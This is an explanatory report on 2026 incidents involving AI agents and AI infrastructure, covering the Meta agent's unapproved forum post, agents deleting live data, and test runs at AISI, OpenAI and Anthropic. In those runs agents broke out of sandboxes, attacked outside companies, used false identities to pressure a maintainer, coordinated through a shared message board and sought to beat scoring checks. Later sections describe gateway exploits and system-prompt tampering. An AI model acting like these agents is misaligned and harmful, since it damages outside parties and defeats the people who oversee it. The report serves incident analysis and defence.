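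An employee at Meta followed incorrect advice from an AI agent. As a result, staff could see company and user data they weren't authorised to see for almost two hours, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). The exposure set off a major security alert, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta said no user data was mishandled and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

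The Information described a rogue agent at Meta that had acted without approval. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton held the engineer who followed the agent's advice responsible. Clayton told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, that a notice identified it as automated, and that the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks.

Clayton is right that the agent did not change anybody's access to data, but it did act without approval when it posted to the forum. The incident report might show how much each mistake contributed. It would be useful to know whether a competent engineer could have spotted the error in the advice, and why one person's change could expose so much data. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) says an employee told The Information that other security issues had made the incident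 more severe, which makes it harder to blame the advice alone.

Nik Kairinos, the head of an AI safety company, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent needed no privileged access to cause the breach, only someone who trusted it. The employee who trusted it had the permissions it lacked, so a review of the agent's own access would have missed the greatest risk. The Verge reported that the issue had been resolved, but Clayton's statements to the publication did not mention any change to the agent or its permission to post.

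### Which incidents would narrower permissions have prevented?

Narrower permissions would probably have prevented the four deletions. They would have done less about the other two incidents.

| Incident | Main cause | Narrower permission | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Access too broad | Read-only access to the live database | Prevents the deletion |
| Grigorev | Access too broad | No right to delete the live system | Prevents the deletion if the limit does not depend on the laptop's settings |
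| Kiro | Access too broad | A role that cannot delete the live environment | Prevents the deletion on either account |
| PocketOS | Credential within reach | A token that can only manage domains | Prevents the deletion with that token |
| Copilot | Rule not enforced | No access to email | Prevents the summaries, but removes a useful function |
| Meta | Person acted on bad advice | Right to draft replies but not to post them | Prevents the unauthorised post, but perhaps not the exposure |

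The condition in Grigorev's case matters because his automation already had the wrong information about which system was live. A safeguard that used the same information could have allowed the deletion. A separate account for the live system, with credentials the agent did not have, would not depend on the laptop being set up correctly.

Companies had already set the narrower permission for Copilot, but Microsoft's code failed to apply it, so rewriting the policy would not have helped. A company can catch this kind of fault by regularly repeating the specialist's test, which was to label a harmless message and ask Copilot about it.

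At Meta, a rule against the agent posting would have kept its answer with the engineer who asked for it. The engineer might then have spotted the mistake or passed the advice on. The Verge says it is unclear whether the engineer had planned to post it. Limiting what the employee who made the change could do would be more dependable, for instance by requiring a second person to approve anything that opens sensitive data to more staff.

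Written instructions are a poor substitute for any of these limits. Besides the failures at Replit and PocketOS, The Decoder mentions a case involving Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division. In February 2026, her agent, which ran on the open-source program OpenClaw, deleted emails after she had told it not to, and carried on when she ordered it to stop.

The agents had enough access to delete Lemkin's, Grigorev's and Crane's data, but all three got it back. PocketOS's customers still lost a working Saturday. Railway already had a 48-hour delay that could have spared them, but it applied the delay only to people using its website, not to programs, including agents, that sent it commands directly.

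## What did the 2026 incidents during AI testing show?

In the summer of 2026, several testers disclosed that their agents had attacked real companies or people during exercises. AI developers and government testers save transcripts of their tests, which list the commands an agent ran and usually include the text in which the model worked out its next step. These transcripts show more about what the agents did than the records of the business incidents, which are incomplete and usually consist of conflicting accounts from a customer and a supplier.

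Most of the exercises were capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a piece of secret data, called the flag, that the tester has hidden there. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To find out the most a model could do, they usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using it for attacks.

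### Open internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared two practice networks by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to reproduce what a capable human attacker could do. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters.

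On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour and then reviewed all 122. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had gone beyond the test 19 times since 25 July, in 10 of the runs.

In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press a maintainer (someone who approves changes to the project) to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Willison (2026), a blogger who keeps a running list of such incidents, reports from AISI's technical paper that an outsider who suspected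 the code tested it in an isolated environment, and that the agent briefly had access to that environment.

This was an authority failure. The agents had internet access for downloading tools, and some of them used it to deceive strangers. They did not break out of their sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Willison calls the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters.

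Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give a misleading 16%, because most of the actions belonged to one agent's campaign to get its code accepted. The false identities and the messages to maintainers followed from the same plan, so counting them separately would overstate how many agents were involved.

The ten runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. If the runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be roughly 5% to 14%, but because some runs influenced others, the uncertainty is greater.

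The 8% also depends on which models AISI chose to run. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

The task itself was part of the cause. In several runs, AISI had set up the instructions wrongly, so the agent concluded that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards less acceptable methods. That cannot be the whole explanation, since some agents used such methods even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

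### A shared package service at OpenAI

OpenAI, unlike AISI, meant to keep its agents off the internet. The intrusion at Hugging Face, from which 17,600 actions have been reconstructed, resulted from OpenAI's tests, in which agents got past the barriers around them.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox. Many tasks require extra software packages, and OpenAI did not want the sandboxes to fetch these from the public internet, so it ran an internal service that downloaded packages and passed them on. According to OpenAI's technical report, many of the sandboxes used the same credential for this service. The sandboxes were supposed to be isolated, but they were all connected to one shared system that could reach the internet.

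The separation between agents failed first. In May, during training runs, agents began leaving files on the package service with notes for other agents. The first was a request for a missing file. The shared credential already allowed the agents to write there, so they did not need to break anything. At this stage, the message board that grew out of these notes was an authority failure.

The barrier between the agents and the internet failed next. Agents exploited flaws in the package software, several of them previously unknown, to make the service contact outside addresses for them. Much like Hardy's compiler, the service had internet access for one purpose and used it for another at someone else's request. This was a containment failure because OpenAI had set up the barrier specifically to confine the agents.

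Most of the agents involved had tasks they could not finish. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 tasks are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI let work longer were also more likely to join the board. This is hard to separate from the effect of unsolved tasks, because an agent that cannot solve its task tends to keep working until it reaches its limit.

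*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

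Few agents found the board, but of the 533 active on it at the height of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. As with AISI's 19 actions, the 700 attackers should not be treated as 700 separate decisions to attack.

The agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to check their method and reject flags obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn about that check, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The effort was pointless in either case, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check the method, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

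In one exchange, an agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems noted that its instructions did not cover this, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on, although the second had no authority to approve the action. The records agent in the earlier address example made the same mistake. Some other agents read the board and refused to take part.

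### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before its agents reached Hugging Face. Its technical report and its summary give this sequence for 2026:

| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance does not reach the leaders who later handle the July incident |
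| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents probing the research network | On-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package service fails under the agents' activity, and staff find that someone has taken administrator control of it | OpenAI takes the service offline, repairs and rebuilds it, and resumes security tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI does not recognise the problem |
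| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion on 16 July; the next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | An alert flags unusual activity linked to the package service | OpenAI stops the tests, connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face; it goes public on 21 July |

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the day OpenAI understood what had happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signs as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's own report supports that reading, and the company accepts that some of the signs should have led to a quicker response.

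In July, staff closed the route the agents had used and removed the shared credential from new work. But they restarted security tests without recognising what the agents' communication meant, and the agents were back on the internet a day later through another route. Repairing one flaw helps little if dozens of agents still have a reason to look for another and nobody is watching them.

This timeline is based on OpenAI's own investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the company detected the incident or how well its safeguards worked, because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour.

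### What happened to Hugging Face

The agents ran commands on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They gained full control of at least one machine and administrator-level access to a group of connected machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for other internal systems. According to OpenAI, they went from a single worker program to administrator access in several places in under 13 hours.

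Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself but did not know whose agents were behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that there was no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets its users download. This matters because altered models or packages could have passed the attack on to many other companies. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. When it published the disclosure, it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer data.

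OpenAI's later report adds that agents read some private test data stored on Hugging Face and copied part of it into a public dataset. They also tried to change the company's private source code, but the change never reached the live service. Other organisations suffered smaller intrusions. Agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, and used it as a base for the attack. The Decoder reports that the agents compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face.

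### A barrier that was missing at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In August the company found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found nothing else as serious.

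All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tasks built by an outside contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open, so the agents did not have to break through a barrier to get out. They also had not been told which systems were part of the exercise. The fault therefore began with people, but the agents then used the open connection to attack companies that had nothing to do with the test.

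In one incident, the invented company in the exercise shared its name with a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public registry that Python programmers use. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems.

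In the third incident, an internal research model failed to reach its practice target and then broke into an unrelated company's application. It stopped once it worked out that the application was real. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic changed its explanation of these events between July and September. In July it attributed them mainly to faulty set-up, because the models' reasoning indicated that they had mistaken real systems for part of the simulation. In its fuller September assessment, Anthropic admits that it should not have relied on that reasoning alone. The Replit agent's account of panicking had already raised the same problem.

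The researchers tested the explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and changing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same results from the incident, one at a time and without the history, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It calls this biased reasoning and describes the behaviour as reckless.

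The other models responded differently. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. The internal model's decision to stop had looked reassuring in July, but the model carried on in most of the later reruns.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would harm a real company.

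Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May and stopped when it recognised them as real, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). The contractor Irregular was involved in both incidents, and in a separate OpenAI incident on Willison's list. A mistake at this one contractor exposed all four developers' models to the internet, so their disclosures are not independent findings. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

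### Do the findings apply to ordinary companies?

The rates found in these tests do not apply to agents such as an office assistant that handles invoices, which resembles neither group of agents tested. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, whereas Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. These rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, mostly for reasons unrelated to the models' tendencies. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and included failed attempts in its count. Anthropic counted only successful intrusions, among a large number of runs in which an agent might have reached the internet.

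The testers also had good reasons to expect less trouble in ordinary use. For the tests, they had removed safeguards that customers normally get. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some experiments. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic found that the misuse filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely.

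These results are encouraging but come from the companies whose models misbehaved. OpenAI calls some of its experiments preliminary, and it already knew what to look for when it improved its monitoring. Anthropic also found that one set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that the environment was simulated.

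Even a hundredfold reduction can leave a large company with a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that agents without safeguards overstepped their authorisation in one out of ten blocked tasks. With safeguards, that would fall to one in a thousand, so a company whose agents ran into 5,000 blocked tasks a month could still expect about five cases. Filters that look for hacking may also miss an agent that does damage with a valid credential, as the PocketOS agent did.

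OpenAI's training records weaken another objection, that the testers had asked for attacks. An agent told to break into a machine can cause an incident just by picking the wrong one, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to hack anything. But the OpenAI agent that first tried to misuse the package service, on 8 May, had only been asked to complete a spreadsheet. The task depended on files it could not open, so it looked for a way around the block. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time. It found that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time directly.

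Both examples come from training, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt's (2026) shorter summary of the outside investigation attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its usual safeguards. Still, a company cannot count on dangerous abilities staying inside laboratories. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were production models, and in August OpenAI expected other developers' models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities of the models in its incident.

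The conditions that turned a blocked task into an intrusion are common in business. Employees' agents read from and write to the same email system, chat channels and document folders. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, compares these shared systems to OpenAI's package service, because one agent can leave instructions in them for the next. If a company gives each agent a separate sandbox but connects them all to one document store, the agents can still pass instructions to each other through that store.

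Exposed credentials are easy to find. OpenAI's agents used 14 Hugging Face credentials from a public dataset, and Gemini found working credentials in a public repository. The companies in Anthropic's tests had weak passwords and services that required no login. These weaknesses also exist outside AI laboratories. Office agents can also be given tasks they cannot finish, for example because a login has lapsed, a file is missing or an instruction contradicts company policy.

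At PocketOS, these conditions occurred together outside a test, with a single agent running a released model. The tests also show what many agents can do when they have days to keep trying and a place to share their results.

Nobody has documented an ordinary business agent inventing false identities or joining others in an attack, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. But the lack of reports is weak evidence that this isn't happening, because detection is so poor. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, and the first two companies it contacted in July had not noticed that an agent had been in their systems.

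## Why do attackers go after the systems around models?

The agents that broke into companies during the 2026 tests often got in through weak passwords, exposed keys and services that required no login. Criminals look for the same openings, and have found them in the gateways, retrieval systems and workflow tools that connect models to other systems. Taking over one of these can give an attacker more access than tricking an agent, because a tricked agent can misuse only its own access, while a gateway may hold credentials that serve every agent in the company.

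### What each component holds

Companies install an AI gateway such as LiteLLM to manage keys and costs in one place and to change model providers without rewriting their software, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). The gateway holds the providers' real keys and its own virtual keys. It may also hold its database's address and password, and a master key that controls the gateway itself. Shriki (2026) points out in *Off Guard*, a study by the cloud security company Wiz, that employees' prompts and the answers they receive also pass through the gateway, so an intruder may be able to read them.

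Clark (2026), who heads threat research at the security company Sysdig, writes in *CVE-2026-42208* that a single entry in LiteLLM's database often holds an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending limit, an Anthropic key with administrator rights over a workspace, and a credential for Amazon's AI service. Clark compares having such a database stolen to losing a whole cloud account.

A retrieval system stores company documents, usually cut into short passages so it can find the relevant ones quickly. It may also keep the names and locations of the original files, and its settings include the keys for the models that read the passages.

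Attackers value workflow tools for the credentials they hold. These tools also run tasks, so an intruder who can add one can often run commands on the company's servers without finding another flaw.

According to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, agents use MCP servers to reach systems such as databases, code repositories, the chat service Slack and companies' private programming interfaces. An intruder who gets into such a server can call its tools directly, with any inputs. Shriki explains that if one tool queries a database, the intruder can query it too. In the refund shop, the agent's instructions would not limit such an intruder, but the payment system's cap still would.

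How far an intruder can get through a gateway's MCP links depends on how the company set them up. LiteLLM has an option that opens an MCP server to every user of the gateway, and its documentation recommends this for low-risk connections such as calendars and internal knowledge bases. But an internal knowledge base can hold some of a company's most sensitive information.

### Three break-ins that Microsoft investigated

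In August 2026 Microsoft described attacks on a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow retrieval system and a Kestra workflow tool. It reconstructed the attacks largely from activity records on the affected systems. It did not name the victims or estimate their losses.

| | LiteLLM (gateway) | RAGFlow (retrieval) | Kestra (workflow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely way in | The gateway, exposed to the internet; the evidence fits two known flaws used together | The application, exposed to the internet | A flaw that let outsiders skip the login |
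| Microsoft's confidence | High for the exposed gateway | High for the exposed application, low for which flaw | High |
| What the attackers took | Provider keys, the master key, the database password, and records of models and virtual keys | Provider keys that people entered after the break-in | Settings of other programs on the machine, which can include cloud keys and passwords |
| How they kept access | An added login key, scheduled tasks, and programs disguised as system services | Hidden code that loaded whenever the application started | A mining program that kept running after the attackers' session closed |
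| How they made money | Cryptocurrency mining | No mining seen; stolen keys can be used at the victim's expense | Cryptocurrency mining |

Cryptocurrency mining means running calculations that earn digital money. When attackers do this on someone else's server, they keep the money and the victim pays for the computing.

The attackers first collected credentials at the gateway, including the password to its database, which ran as a separate cloud service. They used that password to log in to the database and copy more keys, so the break-in spread to a second system without the attackers exploiting another flaw. They also removed the scheduled tasks of rival miners.

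The attack on RAGFlow was slower. The attackers first made the server contact an outside address, probably to test whether they could control it, and ran their own code only several days later. They then hid code in the part of the application where people enter keys for model providers. Whenever someone added a key, the code sent a copy to the attackers, and the application kept working normally.

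A company that suspects someone has stolen its keys will usually replace them, but typing the new keys into this system would have given those to the attackers too. The company would have had to remove the hidden code first.

Kestra is a tool for running tasks, so once the attackers were past the login, they could write a workflow and have Kestra run it. Kestra also had access to the software that managed the other containers on its machine (a container is a package that keeps a program separate from other programs). The attackers used this access to read the other containers' settings. Later they ran another workflow to gather data and saved the results in Kestra's own storage, which left fewer separate files for investigators to find.

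Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers "likely" exploited the exposed services, but has not proved it. For RAGFlow, it could not identify the flaw they used, because their code ran inside the application's own process and the records could not show exactly where. For Kestra, Microsoft's detailed account identifies the login flaw with high confidence, but a summary table in the same post lists it only as relevant background.

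The post is less precise about what the attackers wanted. It calls their aims strikingly similar in all three cases: stealing credentials, keeping access and making money from the victims' computers. Microsoft found no mining in the RAGFlow case, so that case fits only the first two aims. Microsoft also lists an address whose scans targeted several AI systems, but it does not attribute the three break-ins to one group.

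### How quickly attackers used LiteLLM's flaws

On 20 April 2026, the maintainers of the LiteLLM gateway published a notice about a flaw in how it checked keys. The program put whatever key a caller presented directly into the text of a database query, which allowed SQL injection. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an entry in the US government's public database of software flaws, an outsider with no valid key could read the gateway's database and might be able to change it.

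GitHub, where the maintainers had posted the notice, added it on 24 April to its global database, which many companies' automatic alerts draw on. Sysdig recorded the first attempted attack 36 hours and 7 minutes after that listing. Clark counts from the global listing because that is when most defenders could have known, but anyone watching LiteLLM's own page had already had more than five days' notice.

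The attacker went directly to the three tables that hold virtual keys, provider keys and the gateway's settings, and ignored the lists of users and teams. Clark infers that the attacker had read LiteLLM's public database design or had help from a language model. Sysdig saw no sign that anyone used the keys afterwards, so theft was attempted but not confirmed.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited and sets deadlines by which federal civilian agencies must address them. It added this flaw on 8 May and gave agencies three days to act. A company that waited for CISA's listing would have heard about the flaw 12 days after the first recorded attempt to exploit it.

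On 8 June CISA added another LiteLLM flaw, with a deadline of 22 June. The gateway had a feature for testing a new MCP connection before saving it. NVD's *CVE-2026-42271 Detail* explains that anyone with a valid gateway key, even one with few rights, could use the feature to run commands on the server. In some set-ups, a flaw in Starlette, a web package that LiteLLM relies on, meant attackers could do this without a key. Microsoft thinks this combination fits the gateway break-in.

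LiteLLM version 1.83.7 fixed both the database flaw and the command flaw. Sysdig was already urging companies to install it on 27 April, six weeks before CISA listed the command flaw.

In early September, CISA added seven flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, including ones in LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Days later, Shriki described an error in LiteLLM's MCP connection that let in callers with invalid tokens. Wiz had seen attackers using it against decoy servers. In October, Palmer (2026) reported a warning about two further LiteLLM flaws in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*. These flaws could give attackers full administrative control and let them steal API keys (Woollacott, 2026, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key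 theft*).

The evidence for the latest group is weaker. *3 flaws exploited* (Torres, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, has listed three more LiteLLM flaws as exploited, at least one of them since 26 November. CISA had not listed them. Separately, attackers tampered with LiteLLM's packages in March and October.

This record does not prove that LiteLLM is worse than its competitors. It is one of the most popular open-source gateways, so more people look for faults in it, and anyone can read its code. AI also makes the search easier. Wiz's researchers, for example, used Claude Code to go through the code.

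### What this pace means for monthly patching

Many companies install software updates on a fixed day each month. In SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*, Clark says that attackers took an average of 23 days to exploit a flaw in 2025 and now take hours.

If a company installs all its updates on one day in each 30-day cycle, and flaws become public at random points in the cycle, its chance of patching a flaw before the first attack is the number of days between disclosure and that attack, divided by 30.

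| Time from publication to first attack | Chance that the company patches first |
|---|---|
| 23 days (Clark's average for 2025) | 77% |
| 5 days 7 hours (LiteLLM's database flaw, from the maintainers' notice) | 18% |
| 36 hours (the same flaw, from the global listing) | 5% |

The comparison is rough. The 23 days is an average, and attackers exploited some flaws much sooner, so 77% probably overstates how safe a company was if it patched monthly in 2025. The 36 hours comes from a single flaw, although Clark notes that attackers were even faster with marimo, another program. The first attack Sysdig recorded was not necessarily aimed at any particular company, and many companies will have had longer to patch, especially if their gateway was not reachable from the internet.

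Monthly patching protects a company well against attackers who return to old flaws but poorly against those who read new notices, as LiteLLM's two spring flaws show. A company that patched on the first of each month would have installed version 1.83.7 on 1 May, five days after the first recorded attempt on the database flaw. The same update would have fixed the command flaw more than five weeks before CISA reported that attackers were using it.

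A late update closes the flaw, but any key the attackers copied beforehand still works until the company replaces it. An update schedule also covers only software the security team knows about. Clark says application teams frequently set up gateways without a security review, sometimes with keys for live services inside.

### The probe of McKinsey's chatbot

The consulting firm McKinsey has an internal chatbot called Lilli, which answers employees' questions using the firm's research. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent built by CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, got into Lilli's live database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that this took two hours and $20 of model use.

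McKinsey had not commissioned the test. Price had asked a model to suggest well-known organisations that publish rules for reporting security flaws, and it picked McKinsey. He regarded McKinsey's rules as permission for the test.

The agent got into Lilli's database without having to manipulate its model. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 points at which other software could connect to Lilli, 22 of which required no login. One of those 22 recorded employees' searches in the database. Its developers had protected the database query against malicious search terms but not against malicious field names, which the agent used to get in. McKinsey's own scanners had missed the flaw for more than two years.

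CodeWall says the database held 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and the names of 728,000 files. Its agent also found 3.68 million passages from McKinsey's documents. On 1 March, CodeWall told McKinsey what it had found, and the firm closed the open connection points the next day.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the flaw and says the firm fixed it within hours. It adds that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics company, found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data or confidential client information.

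The two accounts are compatible because they mostly cover different things. CodeWall describes what its agent could have reached, and says that it looked at no more than it needed to confirm the flaws. McKinsey addresses only whether anyone accessed clients' information. It does not rule out access to employees' details, and CodeWall reports that its agent retrieved at least one employee's identifier and could read individual search histories.

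CodeWall's totals need more caution. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a post on a personal blog, judges the flaw credible but says the evidence doesn't fully support the claimed scope. CodeWall's usage figures also don't fully account for its message total. It says Lilli has handled over 500,000 prompts a month since launching in 2023. At 500,000 a month from the start of that year, Lilli would have handled about 19 million prompts, or 38 million messages if each received one answer. Heavier use or automatic messages could explain the remaining 8.5 million messages in CodeWall's total, but no outsider has published a check. CodeWall was also looking for customers, and its post ends by inviting companies to get in touch. However, Price says McKinsey's team read and amended CodeWall's post before publication.

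The database also held Lilli's system prompts, the instructions that determine how it answers and what it refuses to do. CodeWall says its agent could have changed these prompts as well as read them. An attacker could, for example, have told Lilli to leave certain risks out of its financial advice, and consultants might have passed that advice on to clients. CodeWall does not report making any such change. A company can record every change to a database table, so CodeWall goes too far when it argues that an altered prompt leaves no trace. It is harder to ensure that someone reads those records and realises that a changed sentence matters.

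### Are these ordinary break-ins?

One objection to treating these attacks as an AI problem is that they are break-ins to ordinary servers. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, made this point about McKinsey. In comments that The Stack published, Rai listed the exposed documentation, the missing logins and the SQL injection, and called them "Classic AppSec failures that just happened to reach an AI system." (AppSec is short for application security.)

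The methods in the other cases were also familiar. The attackers used flaws in login checks and input handling, added login keys so they could return, and disguised their programs as system services. Attackers commonly use hacked servers of any kind to mine cryptocurrency, because mining needs computing power. Kestra supports the objection best, because companies use workflow tools for many jobs that involve no AI, and the attackers there took computing power and general-purpose secrets.

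If attackers use ordinary methods, ordinary defences should work against them. Cosgrove makes the same argument about agents inheriting old weaknesses, and it is more convincing here than for prompt injection. LiteLLM's maintainers fixed the database flaw with the standard remedy for SQL injection, without having to change a model.

But in several cases the attackers chose to steal things specific to AI. The RAGFlow attackers wrote code for the exact place where the application accepts model keys, and did no mining. The attacker observed by Sysdig queried LiteLLM's database only for keys and settings. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that an intruder who entered LiteLLM's own systems in October also searched mainly for model providers' keys. That intruder had found a token on a platform the company used to run agents, and the token gave full owner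 rights over the company's code. The PocketOS agent had similarly found a token that allowed far more than its task required.

Attackers want model keys because they can use them immediately to run models at the victim's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. But the systems around models differ from other targets mainly in how many credentials and connections each one brings together.

Suppose a company has 20 applications that use AI, each with its own provider key. If every application has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, the company will lose an average of 0.4 keys a year (20 × 2%), usually one at a time. If it moves all 20 keys to a gateway that also has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, the average loss is still 0.4 keys a year, but a single break-in now exposes all 20.

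So the gateway does not by itself make the company less safe. It could make the company safer, because the security team has one server to protect instead of 20. If the team halves the gateway's risk to 1%, the average loss halves too. But a server with 20 keys is a better target than a server with one, and if the extra attention from attackers raises the risk to 4%, the average loss doubles. The calculation also counts only the keys, and leaves out the prompts that pass through the gateway and its links to internal systems.

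Companies have faced this trade-off before with password vaults and central login servers. They usually know these systems are sensitive and guard them accordingly, but a gateway may start as a convenience for developers and become critical before anyone reviews it.

The mining can also distract staff from a more serious loss, the theft of credentials. Mining uses a lot of computing power, so staff may notice a slower server or a higher bill. Copying credentials takes a moment and has no such effect. At the LiteLLM gateway, the attackers sent the credentials out before they prepared the machine for mining. If the company had removed the miner and treated the incident as closed, the attackers would still have had its credentials.

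## How do trusted suppliers and stolen keys let attackers in?

In the attacks that Microsoft investigated, the attackers got in through a server that the victim ran. A company that secures its own servers can still be exposed, because it installs software from outside suppliers and gives some of them standing access to its data. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker takes over one supplier and can then reach many of its customers without finding a flaw in any of their systems.

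### The tampered LiteLLM releases of March 2026

Python programmers usually install packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry. If they ask for the LiteLLM gateway without naming a version, they get the newest one. By March 2026, people and automated systems were downloading LiteLLM more than 95 million times a month, according to *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026).

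The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that checks for known flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build system, which tests code changes and publishes new releases. A group known as TeamPCP had tampered with Trivy, and the build system installed the tampered version automatically, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). Build systems often hold the credentials for publishing releases, so a malicious program running inside one can copy them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers appear to have bypassed the company's normal release process and uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

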